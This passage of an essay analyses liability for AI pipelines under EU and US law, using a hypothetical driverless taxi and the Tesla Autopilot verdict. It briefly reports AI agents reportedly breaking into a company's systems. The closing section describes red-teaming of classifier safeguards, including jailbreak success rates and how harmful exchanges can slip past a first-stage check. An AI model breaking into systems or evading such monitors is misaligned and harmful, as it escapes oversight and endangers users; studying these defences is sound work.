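If V were based outside the EU, the pedestrian could also sue the importer or V's authorised representative. If neither existed in the EU, a fulfilment company that stored and shipped the taxis could be liable. A distributor becomes liable only if no liable firm in the EU can be found and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked (Article 8(3)). A company that builds taxis and runs them itself, as Waymo largely does, can be liable as a manufacturer even if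 it never sells one, because Article 4(10)(c) covers products made for the manufacturer's own use.

O does not become a manufacturer just by running taxis, but it could become one in other ways. Article 4(10)(b) would apply if O put its name on the cars so that it appeared to have made them. A logo on a taxi door might not be enough, because it may only show who runs the service. O could also become liable by substantially modifying the taxis outside V's control (Article 8(2)), for instance by installing a faster selector from another supplier without V's consent. Under recital 18, V would not have consented merely by making the installation technically possible.

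Article 2(4)(b) preserves any claim the pedestrian may have against O on other grounds. In Germany, for example, a vehicle's keeper is strictly liable, up to a legal limit, for injuries the vehicle causes in operation. O's motor insurer may well pay first, and could then take over the pedestrian's claim and sue V, R or L (Article 5(2)(a)).

### Obtaining the evidence

Once the pedestrian has shown in court that the claim is plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence that it has (Article 9). V would have to hand over its decision log if the court found this necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may see the documents. It can also require V to present the log in an understandable way, since the pedestrian could learn very little from thousands of lines of raw data.

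EU countries may differ on which documents a court can order a defendant to produce. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that Denmark's draft lets courts order a defendant to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's draft limits such orders to how the defendant presents existing evidence. Recital 42 of the directive supports the Danish approach because it includes documents that a defendant has to create by compiling or classifying its evidence.

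The records of L's simulations could be harder to obtain. Article 9 covers evidence that the defendant has, and recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. If the pedestrian sued only V, and V had no copy of L's test results, the most revealing evidence might never reach the court. Suing L as well would help, but the pedestrian might have to pay L's legal costs if that part of the claim failed. A contract that gives V access to L's tests would therefore help the pedestrian as well as V.

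The time limits for claims also affect how long the firms should keep their records. Claimants have three years to sue after they learned, or could have learned, of the damage, the defect and the liable firm (Article 16). The right normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market (Article 17), or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period. L should therefore keep a working copy of each selector for at least ten years after V sells the last taxi that uses it.

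### When a court presumes a defect or causation

Even with the log, the pedestrian might struggle to explain what happened inside a trained model. Article 10 eases the burden of proof in five situations.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence (Article 10(2)(a)) | The defect | V withholds its decision log |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm (Article 10(2)(b)) | The defect | The taxi lacks a recorder that the law requires |
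| The harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use (Article 10(2)(c)) | The defect | The taxi accelerates into people at a crossing |
| The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect (Article 10(3)) | Causation | A taxi that passes vans too fast hits someone stepping out |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely (Article 10(4)) | The defect, causation or both | Only an expert could explain the selector's pick |

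The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions (Article 10(5)). The last one will probably matter most for learned components. Recital 48 mentions machine learning as a source of complexity, and the claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works to show that proof would be too difficult. Reed Smith points out that Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties" in their proposals. This could conflict with Article 3, which generally forbids countries from making the rules stricter or more lenient.

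The presumptions help the pedestrian more against V than against its suppliers. Suppose the log is lost, and experts agree that either R's layer or L's selector failed but consider the two equally likely. The taxi was defective either way, so the claim against V succeeds. But the pedestrian would have trouble showing which supplier's component was the likely cause.

No law requires V to record the approved set, so leaving it out would not trigger the presumption about missing recorders. Keeping no decision log at all would be a mistake, even though V cannot be made to disclose records it does not have. The pedestrian could still rely on the presumption for excessive difficulty, and V would have no records with which to rebut it or to recover money from R or L.

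### Which defences remain

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market (Article 11(1)(c)). This defence is of little use to V because Article 11(2) removes it when the defect comes from software, a related service or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. V keeps control for as long as it can supply updates (Article 4(5)). If a new perception model makes the taxi dangerous in its third year, V cannot defend itself by arguing that the taxi was safe when O bought it.

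The directive does not oblige V to provide updates, but V can be liable if a missing update leaves the taxi unsafe. Recital 51 makes an exception when the owner fails to install a security or safety update that the manufacturer supplied. V should therefore record when it offered O each update and whether O installed it.

Control could also be a problem for R. Suppose V loosens a limit in R's settings file after delivery, and the rule layer then approves a dangerous pass. R would argue that its product was safe when delivered. But a manufacturer's control includes modifications that it authorises or consents to, and R's contract allows V to edit the settings. A court might decide that R had kept control and had lost this defence. R would then have to argue that V's design or instructions caused the defect.

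Another defence applies when compliance with the law caused the defect (Article 11(1)(d)). R might be able to use this defence if a rule against crossing a solid line keeps the taxi in the path of a skidding lorry, provided that traffic law allowed no exception. The defence would not help in the van collision, because the law allowed the taxi to pass the van at 40 km/h but did not require it to.

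The "development risk" defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time (Article 11(1)(e)). The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a firm's own ignorance is not enough (recital 52). L would have no hope of using this defence because of its simulations. Under Article 18, countries may depart from the defence to some extent. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it and Germany will mostly keep it.

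None of the firms can reduce its liability by showing that a third party also contributed to the harm (Article 13). V still owes the pedestrian the full amount even if the van was parked illegally or O's supervisor carelessly let the taxi continue. But a court may reduce the award if the pedestrian was at fault. If the damages were €600,000 and a court assigned the pedestrian 20% of the fault, the award would fall to €480,000. The pedestrian's causal share in the Shapley example would not determine that percentage.

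### The component maker's defence

Article 11(1)(f) gives R and L a defence that V does not have. A component maker is not liable if it proves that the finished product's defect is attributable to the product's design or to instructions the product's manufacturer gave the component maker.

This rule is reasonable because R cannot redesign the taxi and may know nothing about the selector that V will connect to R's rule layer. If R were liable for every unsafe combination, it would have to investigate each customer's whole vehicle or charge enough to cover risks it could not see.

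However, the defence may benefit a supplier that asks no questions. Its wording makes no exception for a component maker that knew about the danger. L could argue that V told it to keep journeys short, that the selector did so, and that the missing rule was a fault in V's design. On a literal reading, L's silence about the simulations would not defeat that argument.

A court could answer that V asked for short journeys but never told L to train a selector that passes parked vans at speed. L chose the rewards and the training scenes, so the defect is partly attributable to L. The directive does not specify what happens when a defect is attributable to both the integrator and the component maker. Because L bears the burden of proof, it is reasonable to refuse the defence when L's own choices contributed substantially to the defect. Until a court decides, neither V nor L can safely assume that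 it would win.

### Recovering the money from another firm

If several firms are liable for the same damage, their liability is joint and several, so the pedestrian can claim the whole sum from any of them (Article 12(1)). If V and R are both liable for the same €600,000 and R has only €100,000 left, the pedestrian can still collect the full amount from V. V therefore bears the risk that R goes bankrupt, rather than the pedestrian.

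The firm that paid can pursue the others under Article 14. The directive contains no formula for dividing the compensation, so national law determines how much the firm gets back. A court might consider the contracts, how careless each firm was and the results of a replay, and it might give any of these more weight than an engineer would expect.

Under Article 12(2), V cannot recover from the supplier of a software component if the supplier was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market and V agreed in the contract to give up that right. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. These figures include those of partner and linked companies, so a large group cannot qualify simply by putting its software team in a small subsidiary.

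This exception applies only if the contract contains a waiver. Without one, V can still seek repayment from R, even if R is small. Freeman and colleagues found that the German and Slovak drafts left the provision out. Germany considered it unnecessary because firms could already agree to such waivers under contract law. V should work out what a waiver is worth before signing one. If V can recover nothing from R, a 2% annual chance of a €600,000 claim caused by R's software costs V an average of €12,000 a year, so V could ask for a discount of about that much.

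No contract can limit what the firms owe the pedestrian (Article 15). V and R may agree that R will never repay more than €50,000, but the pedestrian can still claim the full €600,000 from R if R's component was defective. To keep its share at €50,000, R would need V to promise to reimburse it for anything above that amount (an indemnity). National law cannot cap liability to the injured person either (recital 56).

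### R's layer approved an option it should have barred

Suppose V has added the missing speed rule to R's contract, but R's code contains a bug. The rule layer approves a pass at 40 km/h beside a parked van, L's selector picks it, and the taxi injures someone. The damages are €600,000.

The injured person can sue V and R. R cannot use the component maker's defence, because V's instructions were correct and R failed to follow them. If V pays, it can normally expect to recover from R. V would still bear the loss to the extent that R was insolvent, or if R was a small firm and V had waived its claim.

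L's position depends on how often the selector picks a harmful option when R's layer makes a mistake. If it does so in only 1 out of 100 such scenes, as its contract allows, L has a decent argument that the selector was not defective. The contract is only evidence, because the legal test is the safety that the public is entitled to expect. If the selector picks the harmful option in 60% of the runs, L is probably liable too. L could not use the component maker's defence just by blaming R, because a bug in another supplier's code is not an instruction from V to L and is probably not part of the taxi's design.

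If both are liable, V could use the replay from the Shapley example as evidence. Under the shares calculated with the selector limit in L's contract, R would pay €305,000 and L would pay €295,000. A court might instead put most of the cost on R for breaking an explicit safety rule.

### Both stages met their specifications, but the combination was unsafe

This is the original van collision. V is liable because the taxi was defective, even though neither supplier had broken its contract.

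The pedestrian could sue R, but would have to show that R's rule layer was defective even though it checks legality correctly. If the court agreed, R could still argue that the taxi's defect came from V's design and instructions, and would probably win. The claim against L is stronger because the selector was more directly dangerous, but the uncertainty about the component maker's defence applies here.

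If both suppliers escape liability, V pays the whole €600,000 and cannot recover any of it under Article 14, which allows claims only against other firms liable under Article 8. A claim for breach of contract would also fail, because R and L did what their contracts required. If L's contract had required it to report dangerous test results, its silence would have been a breach, and V could have claimed its loss from L even if the component maker's defence protected L from the pedestrian's claim.

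| | R's layer approved a barred option | Both stages met their specifications |
|---|---|---|
| V | Liable to the pedestrian | Liable to the pedestrian |
| R | Liable to the pedestrian | Probably not liable |
| L | Liable if the selector was also defective | Uncertain |
| O | Liable only under other national rules, unless it counts as a manufacturer | The same |
| Who finally pays | Usually R, perhaps with L | Probably V, unless L is liable or broke a contract |
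| Main uncertainty | How national law would divide the cost between R and L | Whether L can use the component maker's defence |

In the second case, if V went bankrupt and R and L both had a defence, the pedestrian would have no manufacturer left to sue. The pedestrian would then depend on insurance, a claim against O or a national compensation scheme, which Article 8(5) permits but does not require. A country that licenses driverless taxis should therefore make sure that manufacturers in V's position carry enough insurance.

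### What remains for national fault law

The European Commission proposed a second directive for harm caused by AI, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The proposal covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output.

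Without it, national fault law governs several kinds of claim that the product directive does not cover. If O sent its taxis out on ice, the pedestrian might have to prove that O was careless, without help from Articles 9 and 10. The same would be true of a claim that L negligently failed to pass on its test results. People who suffer purely financial loss or discrimination also need another legal basis, as do companies. Harm during testing may also fall outside the directive, because a manufacturer is not liable under it for a product it never placed on the market or put into service (Article 11(1)(a)).

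In October 2026, the European Parliament debated whether to revive AI liability rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Socialist MEP Alex Agius Saliba called the rules' withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which people would naturally hold the manufacturer liable. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the Socialist MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain.

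The product directive already treats commercial AI software much like a phone charger, so the charger comparison is not the best argument for a new law. Van Sparrentak's call to cover testing and development is a stronger argument. Stanciuc mentions that OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during the summer of 2026, and the product directive would not compensate a company for an incident like that.

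Arba Kokalari, a centre-right MEP, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force, and that new liability rules would add costs and uncertainty before firms have adapted to the existing ones. But the AI Act mainly regulates how firms build and use AI systems, and an injured person cannot claim damages under it. A better argument for waiting is that the product directive covers the most serious physical harms, and courts have not yet shown how well it works. The Commission does not have to evaluate the directive until December 2030 (Article 20), so people harmed by careless deployers may have to rely on 27 different national laws for some years.

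## Deciding who pays under United States tort law

The United States leaves product liability mostly to the states, whose courts have developed it case by case. If the taxi had hit the pedestrian in Miami, therefore, no single statute would settle the claim. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Each state can adopt, change or ignore it. As in Europe, the pedestrian can usually sue V without proving carelessness, but the evidence needed depends on the kind of defect.

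### Three kinds of defect

A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, like a taxi whose copy of the selector became corrupted during installation. It has a design defect if the design itself is unsafe, so that every copy is dangerous. A product can also be defective because its warnings or instructions are inadequate.

The injured person would often prefer to prove a manufacturing defect, because that requires comparing the product only with its own design. The plaintiffs in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a Tesla Autopilot crash, argued that mistakes in AI software might count as manufacturing defects. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida rejected this argument in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), because nothing suggested that this car's software differed from what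 Tesla intended. By that reasoning, a dangerous preference in L's selector is a design defect, since every taxi has the same selector. A bug in R's code is harder to classify, because it departs from what R intended but is present in every taxi.

L's silence about its simulations could matter under the third kind of defect, failure to warn. Judge Bloom noted that Florida courts allow failure-to-warn claims by people who never bought or used the product. In one case, a woman sued a paint maker for failing to warn the painters at her workplace. The pedestrian could similarly argue that L should have warned V, but would have to show that V would have acted on the warning.

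### Two tests for a defective design

Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in its intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The pedestrian could argue that people expect a taxi to slow down beside a parked van. The test is less helpful when ordinary people have no clear expectation, for instance about how likely it should be that an obstacle is real before a car brakes in front of a lorry.

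Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. The Restatement recommends this test for most design claims, while Florida lets claimants use it, the consumer-expectations test, or both. Many states, including Texas, require proof of a safer alternative. In California, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Claims based on the same evidence might therefore have different outcomes in California and Texas.

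Florida also tells juries to consider the state of the art when the product was made, rather than when it caused the injury. This rule is hard to apply to software that is updated later. If V built the taxi in 2026 and installed a new selector in 2028, it would make sense to judge the selector by the state of the art in 2028, but the statute refers only to the time of manufacture.

### What counts as an alternative design in a pipeline

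A stricter rule is the easiest alternative to prove, because an expert can explain its effect to a jury without examining the selector's internals. On V's assumptions about braking and visibility, a limit of 16 km/h beside parked vehicles would have let the taxi stop within 5 metres. A 30-metre pass would have taken about four seconds longer than at 40 km/h.

Showing that a different threshold would have been safer takes more evidence, because changing the threshold can cause other accidents. If perception treated every faint shape as a person, the taxi would hit fewer pedestrians but brake suddenly more often. The pedestrian's expert would have to show that the new threshold would reduce total harm, which requires V's recorded drives as well as the log of this collision.

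Retraining the selector is the hardest alternative to prove. The Restatement's commentary does not require the claimant to build a prototype, but an expert who only asserts that a retrained selector would have waited can be challenged. The expert would do better to replay the scene with an existing selector, such as an earlier release from L or a competitor's product. The expert should also test that selector on ordinary journeys, because one that waits indefinitely behind every van is not a reasonable alternative.

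### When a component supplier is liable

Under Section 5 of the Restatement, a component supplier is liable if the component is itself defective and the defect causes the harm. The supplier is also liable if it substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

R would probably avoid liability under the second rule. According to the Restatement's commentary, a supplier does not substantially participate just by building a component to the buyer's specifications or giving technical advice. R wrote a legality check to V's order and never saw the selector. Unless a court finds that checking only legality makes a rule layer defective in itself, the pedestrian's claim is against V and perhaps L.

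L's position changes if it tunes the selector to R's rules. Suppose V gives L a month of R's recorded lists. In training, the selector learns that R's layer never approves a manoeuvre that would hit a visible object, so it stops leaving extra room and takes the fastest option. L also advises V to offer passes at only 10 and 40 km/h, because widely spaced choices make the selector more predictable. The same selector might be safe behind a rule layer that allowed for hidden pedestrians. L has helped design the combination, and a court could hold L liable for that design even if the selector is not defective on its own.

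This gives L a reason to avoid working with V, and L's lawyers might advise against any joint work, even though V needs L to test the selector with R's real lists. Measuring the selector's behaviour looks more like a technical service, while retraining it to suit R's lists looks like design, but a court might not distinguish them that way. V could agree to reimburse L for liability from integration faults that L reported promptly, but not for any it concealed.

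Under Section 5, the pedestrian must prove that L participated in the integration, whereas in Europe L must prove the component maker's defence.

### Comparative fault and missing shares

American juries usually divide fault into percentages. In most states, claimants recover nothing if they bear more than half the fault, and in some of these states exactly half is enough. California and New York reduce the award in such cases instead of denying it. In a few states, including Maryland and Virginia, a claimant who was at all careless, such as a pedestrian who stepped out without looking, normally cannot recover for negligence.

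States also differ on who covers the share of a party that cannot pay. Suppose a jury values the pedestrian's loss at $600,000, of which $200,000 is medical bills and lost pay. It puts 40% of the fault on V for the taxi's design and 60% on O for running it with worn brakes. O is bankrupt and uninsured.

| State | Rule | V pays | The pedestrian goes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Each liable party owes the whole sum | $600,000 | $0 |
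| California | Each owes all the economic loss, but only its own share of the rest | $360,000 | $240,000 |
| Texas | A party owes the whole sum only if its share is above 50% | $240,000 | $360,000 |
| Florida | Each owes only its own share | $240,000 | $360,000 |

California's courts make an exception for firms that supplied the same defective product. If L were bankrupt and L's selector had caused the whole injury, V could not reduce what it owed by L's share of the fault.

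### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot steered and controlled the speed, but McGee was legally the driver and had to watch the road. The car's cruise control limited its speed to 45 mph on roads like this one. McGee overrode the limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering.

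McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it did not sound an alert or brake. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert about 1.65 seconds before impact. At 62 mph, a car travels about 46 metres in that time, too little for a distracted driver to look up, react and stop. The car ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

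McGee admitted that he could have prevented the crash by looking up, but he also testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. In three months, he had received 23 "strikeouts", Autopilot's penalty for inattention. This rule layer was a weak safeguard because a driver could reset it in a few seconds. McGee often did so by pulling over, shifting into Park and back into Drive, and turning Autopilot on again. Tesla had recorded this misuse without significantly restricting his access to the feature.

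The owner's manual described Autosteer, the steering feature, as intended only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers use it elsewhere. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented this, monitored drivers better, and made the car warn McGee or brake. Judge Bloom allowed the design and warning claims to go to trial. McGee's fault did not automatically excuse Tesla, because an injury can have several legal causes if each contributes substantially to it.

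She also found that the car's on-screen messages were closer to instructions than warnings. They told McGee to pay attention without mentioning that he might kill someone. The manual did mention death, but McGee had not read it. She let the jury decide whether Tesla had made it too hard to find.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025, the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued Angulo's loss at $70 million, according to Tesla's post-trial motion (Tesla (2025)), and awarded Benavides Leon's parents $59 million before any reduction for fault, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. Tesla's share came to about $42.6 million. Florida's rule did not require Tesla to cover McGee's share of $86.4 million. In Massachusetts, Tesla might have owed the plaintiffs all $129 million.

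The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. In February 2025, a Florida appeals court had refused to allow such damages in another Autopilot case. Judge Bloom distinguished that case because this one included evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have fixed it. After an earlier fatal crash, federal investigators had recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and Tesla had not responded. This reasoning may matter to a supplier in L's position, since it too had seen a danger and said nothing.

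In its motion, Tesla attacked each proposed alternative design. It argued that, of more than 70 car models with driver assistance in 2019, only one, a hands-free Cadillac, restricted the feature by location, and only four used cameras to watch the driver. It also argued that automatic braking in 2019 responded to the rear of a vehicle in the same lane, so no car would have stopped for the Tahoe. Tesla said its car's detection of the Tahoe came from a "shadow mode" that collected data for future features and could not operate the brakes.

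The argument about braking is the strongest of these, because a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing. The argument about location is weaker, because the Cadillac shows that the restriction was technically possible and Tesla's manual named the roads where drivers should use Autosteer. Tesla has a better reply on causation. McGee's hands were on the wheel and his foot was on the accelerator, and he might have reached for his phone in any car. The plaintiffs' expert, Mary Cummings, conceded that nobody could know he would have behaved differently without Autopilot.

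Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Judge Bloom denied Tesla's motion in February 2026, finding that the evidence more than supported the verdict. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement, according to the electric-car news site Electrek (2026). It has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

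In *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber, a business federation, and three other trade groups support Tesla. They argue that the verdict punishes a company for offering one safety feature without adding more, and warn that manufacturers will respond by abandoning such features. This could happen, but V can also reduce its exposure to liability by restricting a feature to suitable roads, which costs much less than abandoning it.

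The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the judgment, or at least to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Tech, 2026). That limit would reduce Tesla's total from about $243 million to about $170 million. Tesla argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages here to the amount of the compensation, which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

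### What the percentages leave open

The verdict shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible even when the driver admits fault and was overriding part of the system. This makes it harder to use the driver as a moral crumple zone. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that this was the first such case in which the victim was a third party. That matters because a driver found 67% at fault would recover nothing in most states, however badly the manufacturer had designed the car.

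But 33% is a jury's judgment about Tesla as a whole. Nobody calculated it from a replay, and it does not show how much weight the jurors gave to the missing road restriction, the driver monitoring or the brakes. It should not become a standard share for partly automated cars, because a jury could reasonably have chosen very different numbers if McGee had kept his foot off the accelerator or if Tesla had locked him out after his third strikeout.

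The case also leaves the dispute between R and L unresolved. Cummings could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed on its own. The claim survived that uncertainty partly because Tesla was responsible for both systems. If separate suppliers had made them, the plaintiffs could still have sued the carmaker, but would have struggled to prove a case against either supplier. The judge did not have to apply Section 5 because no supplier was a defendant.

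Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted crash data. Tesla argues in its motion that the judge had already rejected the claim that Tesla withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and that raising the subject unfairly prejudiced the jury. V can avoid much of this kind of dispute by giving R, L and the injured person's experts the same copy of the log soon after a crash.

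A second trial might have clarified some of these points, but Tesla settled. The lawsuit was over a fatal 2023 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck, according to *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* (Lambert, 2026). Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the software, the driver or Tesla's marketing was to blame.

### Judging the product, the driver or neither

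Legal scholars disagree about whether courts should look for product defects. Mark Geistfeld's *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) argues that existing product liability law can handle driverless cars, largely by judging how the whole fleet performs. The best argument for defect analysis is that it focuses on something a firm can fix. If a court finds that V should have had a speed rule for driving beside parked vans, V can add the rule to every taxi.

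Tort litigation is expensive. The *Benavides* family sued in April 2021 and got a verdict more than four years later, after a 98-page ruling on the experts and the legal claims. The expense may be justified when someone has died. But if the pedestrian had a broken wrist and a claim worth $40,000, and the expert work cost $150,000, few lawyers would take the case. A learned component adds to the expense because the expert may have to test an alternative model instead of pointing to a bad line of code.

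Sometimes a claimant can avoid part of that work. Many states let a jury infer a defect when a product malfunctions in normal use in a way that ordinarily happens only if it is defective. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, reports that a Florida appeals court upheld a $103 million award against Ford in August 2026 over a modified Mustang that exploded. This inference would help if V's taxi suddenly swerved into a wall. It would help less in the van collision, where every stage worked as its maker intended, and it would not distinguish between R and L.

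Another approach treats the system as a driver and judges whether it drove carelessly. Ryan Abbott's *The Reasonable Computer* (2018) proposes judging a computer's act by a negligence standard once computers are safer than people at the task. The manufacturer would pay if the act fell short. To prove fault, the pedestrian would need only video, the taxi's speed and the jurors' ordinary knowledge of driving. This is about as little proof as a fault-based rule can require, and the standard matches the careful-driver standard in the UN rules.

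However, a human standard can be too lenient. If a taxi's sensors could have detected a cyclist in fog but a human driver could not, V might escape liability for ignoring the sensors. Abbott expects the standard to rise eventually to that of a reasonable computer. The claimant would then need experts to establish what other computers can do, which would remove much of the saving.

No-fault schemes avoid both inquiries. In *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019), Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin propose that manufacturers pay for injuries arising from the operation of highly automated vehicles, in place of most lawsuits. An injured person would have to prove little more than the injury and the vehicle's involvement. David Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* (2014) suggests treating the firms behind a driverless car as a common enterprise that shares liability,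 so the pedestrian would not have to establish whether R or L was responsible.

The main objection is that V would pay for some accidents that no reasonable design could have prevented. If every manufacturer paid the same $500 per car into a fund, V would save nothing by adding its missing rule, so the fee should depend on each fleet's injury record. V would still have to investigate if it wanted L to pay part of the cost.

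For driverless taxis, it seems best to base the pedestrian's claim against V on the driver standard and keep defect analysis for the later claims between V, R and L. Those firms have the logs, and the sums at stake across a fleet can justify hiring experts. The driver standard works badly for a car like McGee's. McGee was legally the driver, so a court that asked only who drove carelessly would blame him without examining the design that let him keep resetting his own lockouts.

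## Dividing duties between a language model and its classifiers

A chatbot can also be a hybrid pipeline, and the firm that runs it faces many of V's problems. In an invented example, Firm D is an online pharmacy whose chatbot answers customers' questions. Firm M trained the chatbot's language model, and Firm C sells classifiers for detecting harmful messages. D is both integrator and deployer because it assembles and runs the pipeline. A customer's message can pass through six stages.

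| Stage | What it does | Closest part of V's taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | States in prose what the chatbot may help with | The traffic code and V's contracts |
| Input classifier | Scores the customer's message and can stop it | None |
| Language model | Writes the reply, or refuses if its training taught it to | L's selector |
| Output classifier | Scores the reply and can stop it | R's rule layer, but learned |
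| Action permissions | Limit what the model can do outside the conversation, such as issue a refund | R's rule layer |
| Human review | Staff read flagged conversations and decide what to do about them | O's remote supervisors, but often hours later |

A classifier flags a conversation when its score crosses a threshold. Depending on the settings, the flag might block the reply, send the conversation to a reviewer, or do both.

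The checker in a language model pipeline is usually a learned classifier. Its developers can only report how often it was right in tests, whereas the developers of a fixed rule, such as a speed formula, can prove that their code applies it correctly.

A language model also has too many possible replies for anyone to draw up an approved set in advance, whereas R's layer received only a few manoeuvres and approved some of them. The model builds its reply from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and might choose each one from a vocabulary of 100,000. At that size, even a three-token reply has a million billion possible forms. D's log can store the reply and its scores, but not the safer replies the model might have written. An investigator has to rerun the conversation many times to find out how often the model would have given a safer reply.

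Action permissions are the exception. D can let the chatbot look up orders and issue refunds of up to €50, and forbid everything else. Ordinary code can enforce that list, and an engineer can test every entry, so D should put its firmest limits there. If the chatbot must never change a prescription, D should withhold permission to do so instead of asking the model not to.

The remaining rules are in prose, and developers must translate them into behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains its classifiers on artificial examples based on a written "constitution" that describes allowed and forbidden content. If such a classifier blocks a chemistry teacher's harmless question, the fault might lie in the constitution, the examples or the threshold. Different people may be responsible for each, so the log should record which version of each was used.

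### What published tests measured

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system in which one classifier checks the user's message and another checks the model's reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system's successor, reports that the original needed 23% more computing and refused 0.38% of real traffic. The later paper's tests covered only help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they are no evidence about fraud or self-harm.

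In a red-teaming exercise, Anthropic paid outsiders to try to get forbidden answers to eight questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of points. An answer counted as harmful if it covered at least half as many points as the answer from a model without safeguards. A method that got harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Real traffic refused |
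|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and reply together | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The first row shows a later build of the 2025 design, with thresholds chosen to refuse about 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. That may be why it refused less of the real traffic than the original did.

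The designs in the last two rows use less compute for two reasons. They run a newer version of the larger classifier, which alone cuts compute to about a third of the second row's, and they run it on only some exchanges (a question and its reply). Suppose the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. The design in the third row runs a small classifier, which uses about a third as much, on every exchange and passes about 10% on to the larger one, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. In the last row, the first check is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the numbers the language model computes internally while it writes. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of exchanges, so the total is about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the third row's.

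This creates a second threshold that someone must be responsible for. If a harmful exchange scores too low on the first check, it never reaches the larger classifier. D should therefore ask for test results for the first check alone as well as for the whole system.

The vulnerability counts are too small to rank the newer systems. If the last system were as easy to defeat as the one above it, 198,000 attempts would reveal 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 48% chance of finding one or none. The rounds also differed in which model the classifiers guarded, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some of them. The cost saving is much better established than the safety gain over the system in the third row.

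No tester found a method that got all eight answers from the last system at half the detail of an unguarded model. Testers in the paid programme found no such method for the third system either, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort. A programme's failure to find such a method is therefore weaker evidence of a system's security than it seems.

In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded attempts, roughly 1.4% succeeded against the best probe working alone. This is the closest figure to a catch rate, but it doesn't show that the probe catches 98.6% of harmful conversations. Some of the attempts may have failed without any classifier, and people who know which classifier they face will change their approach.

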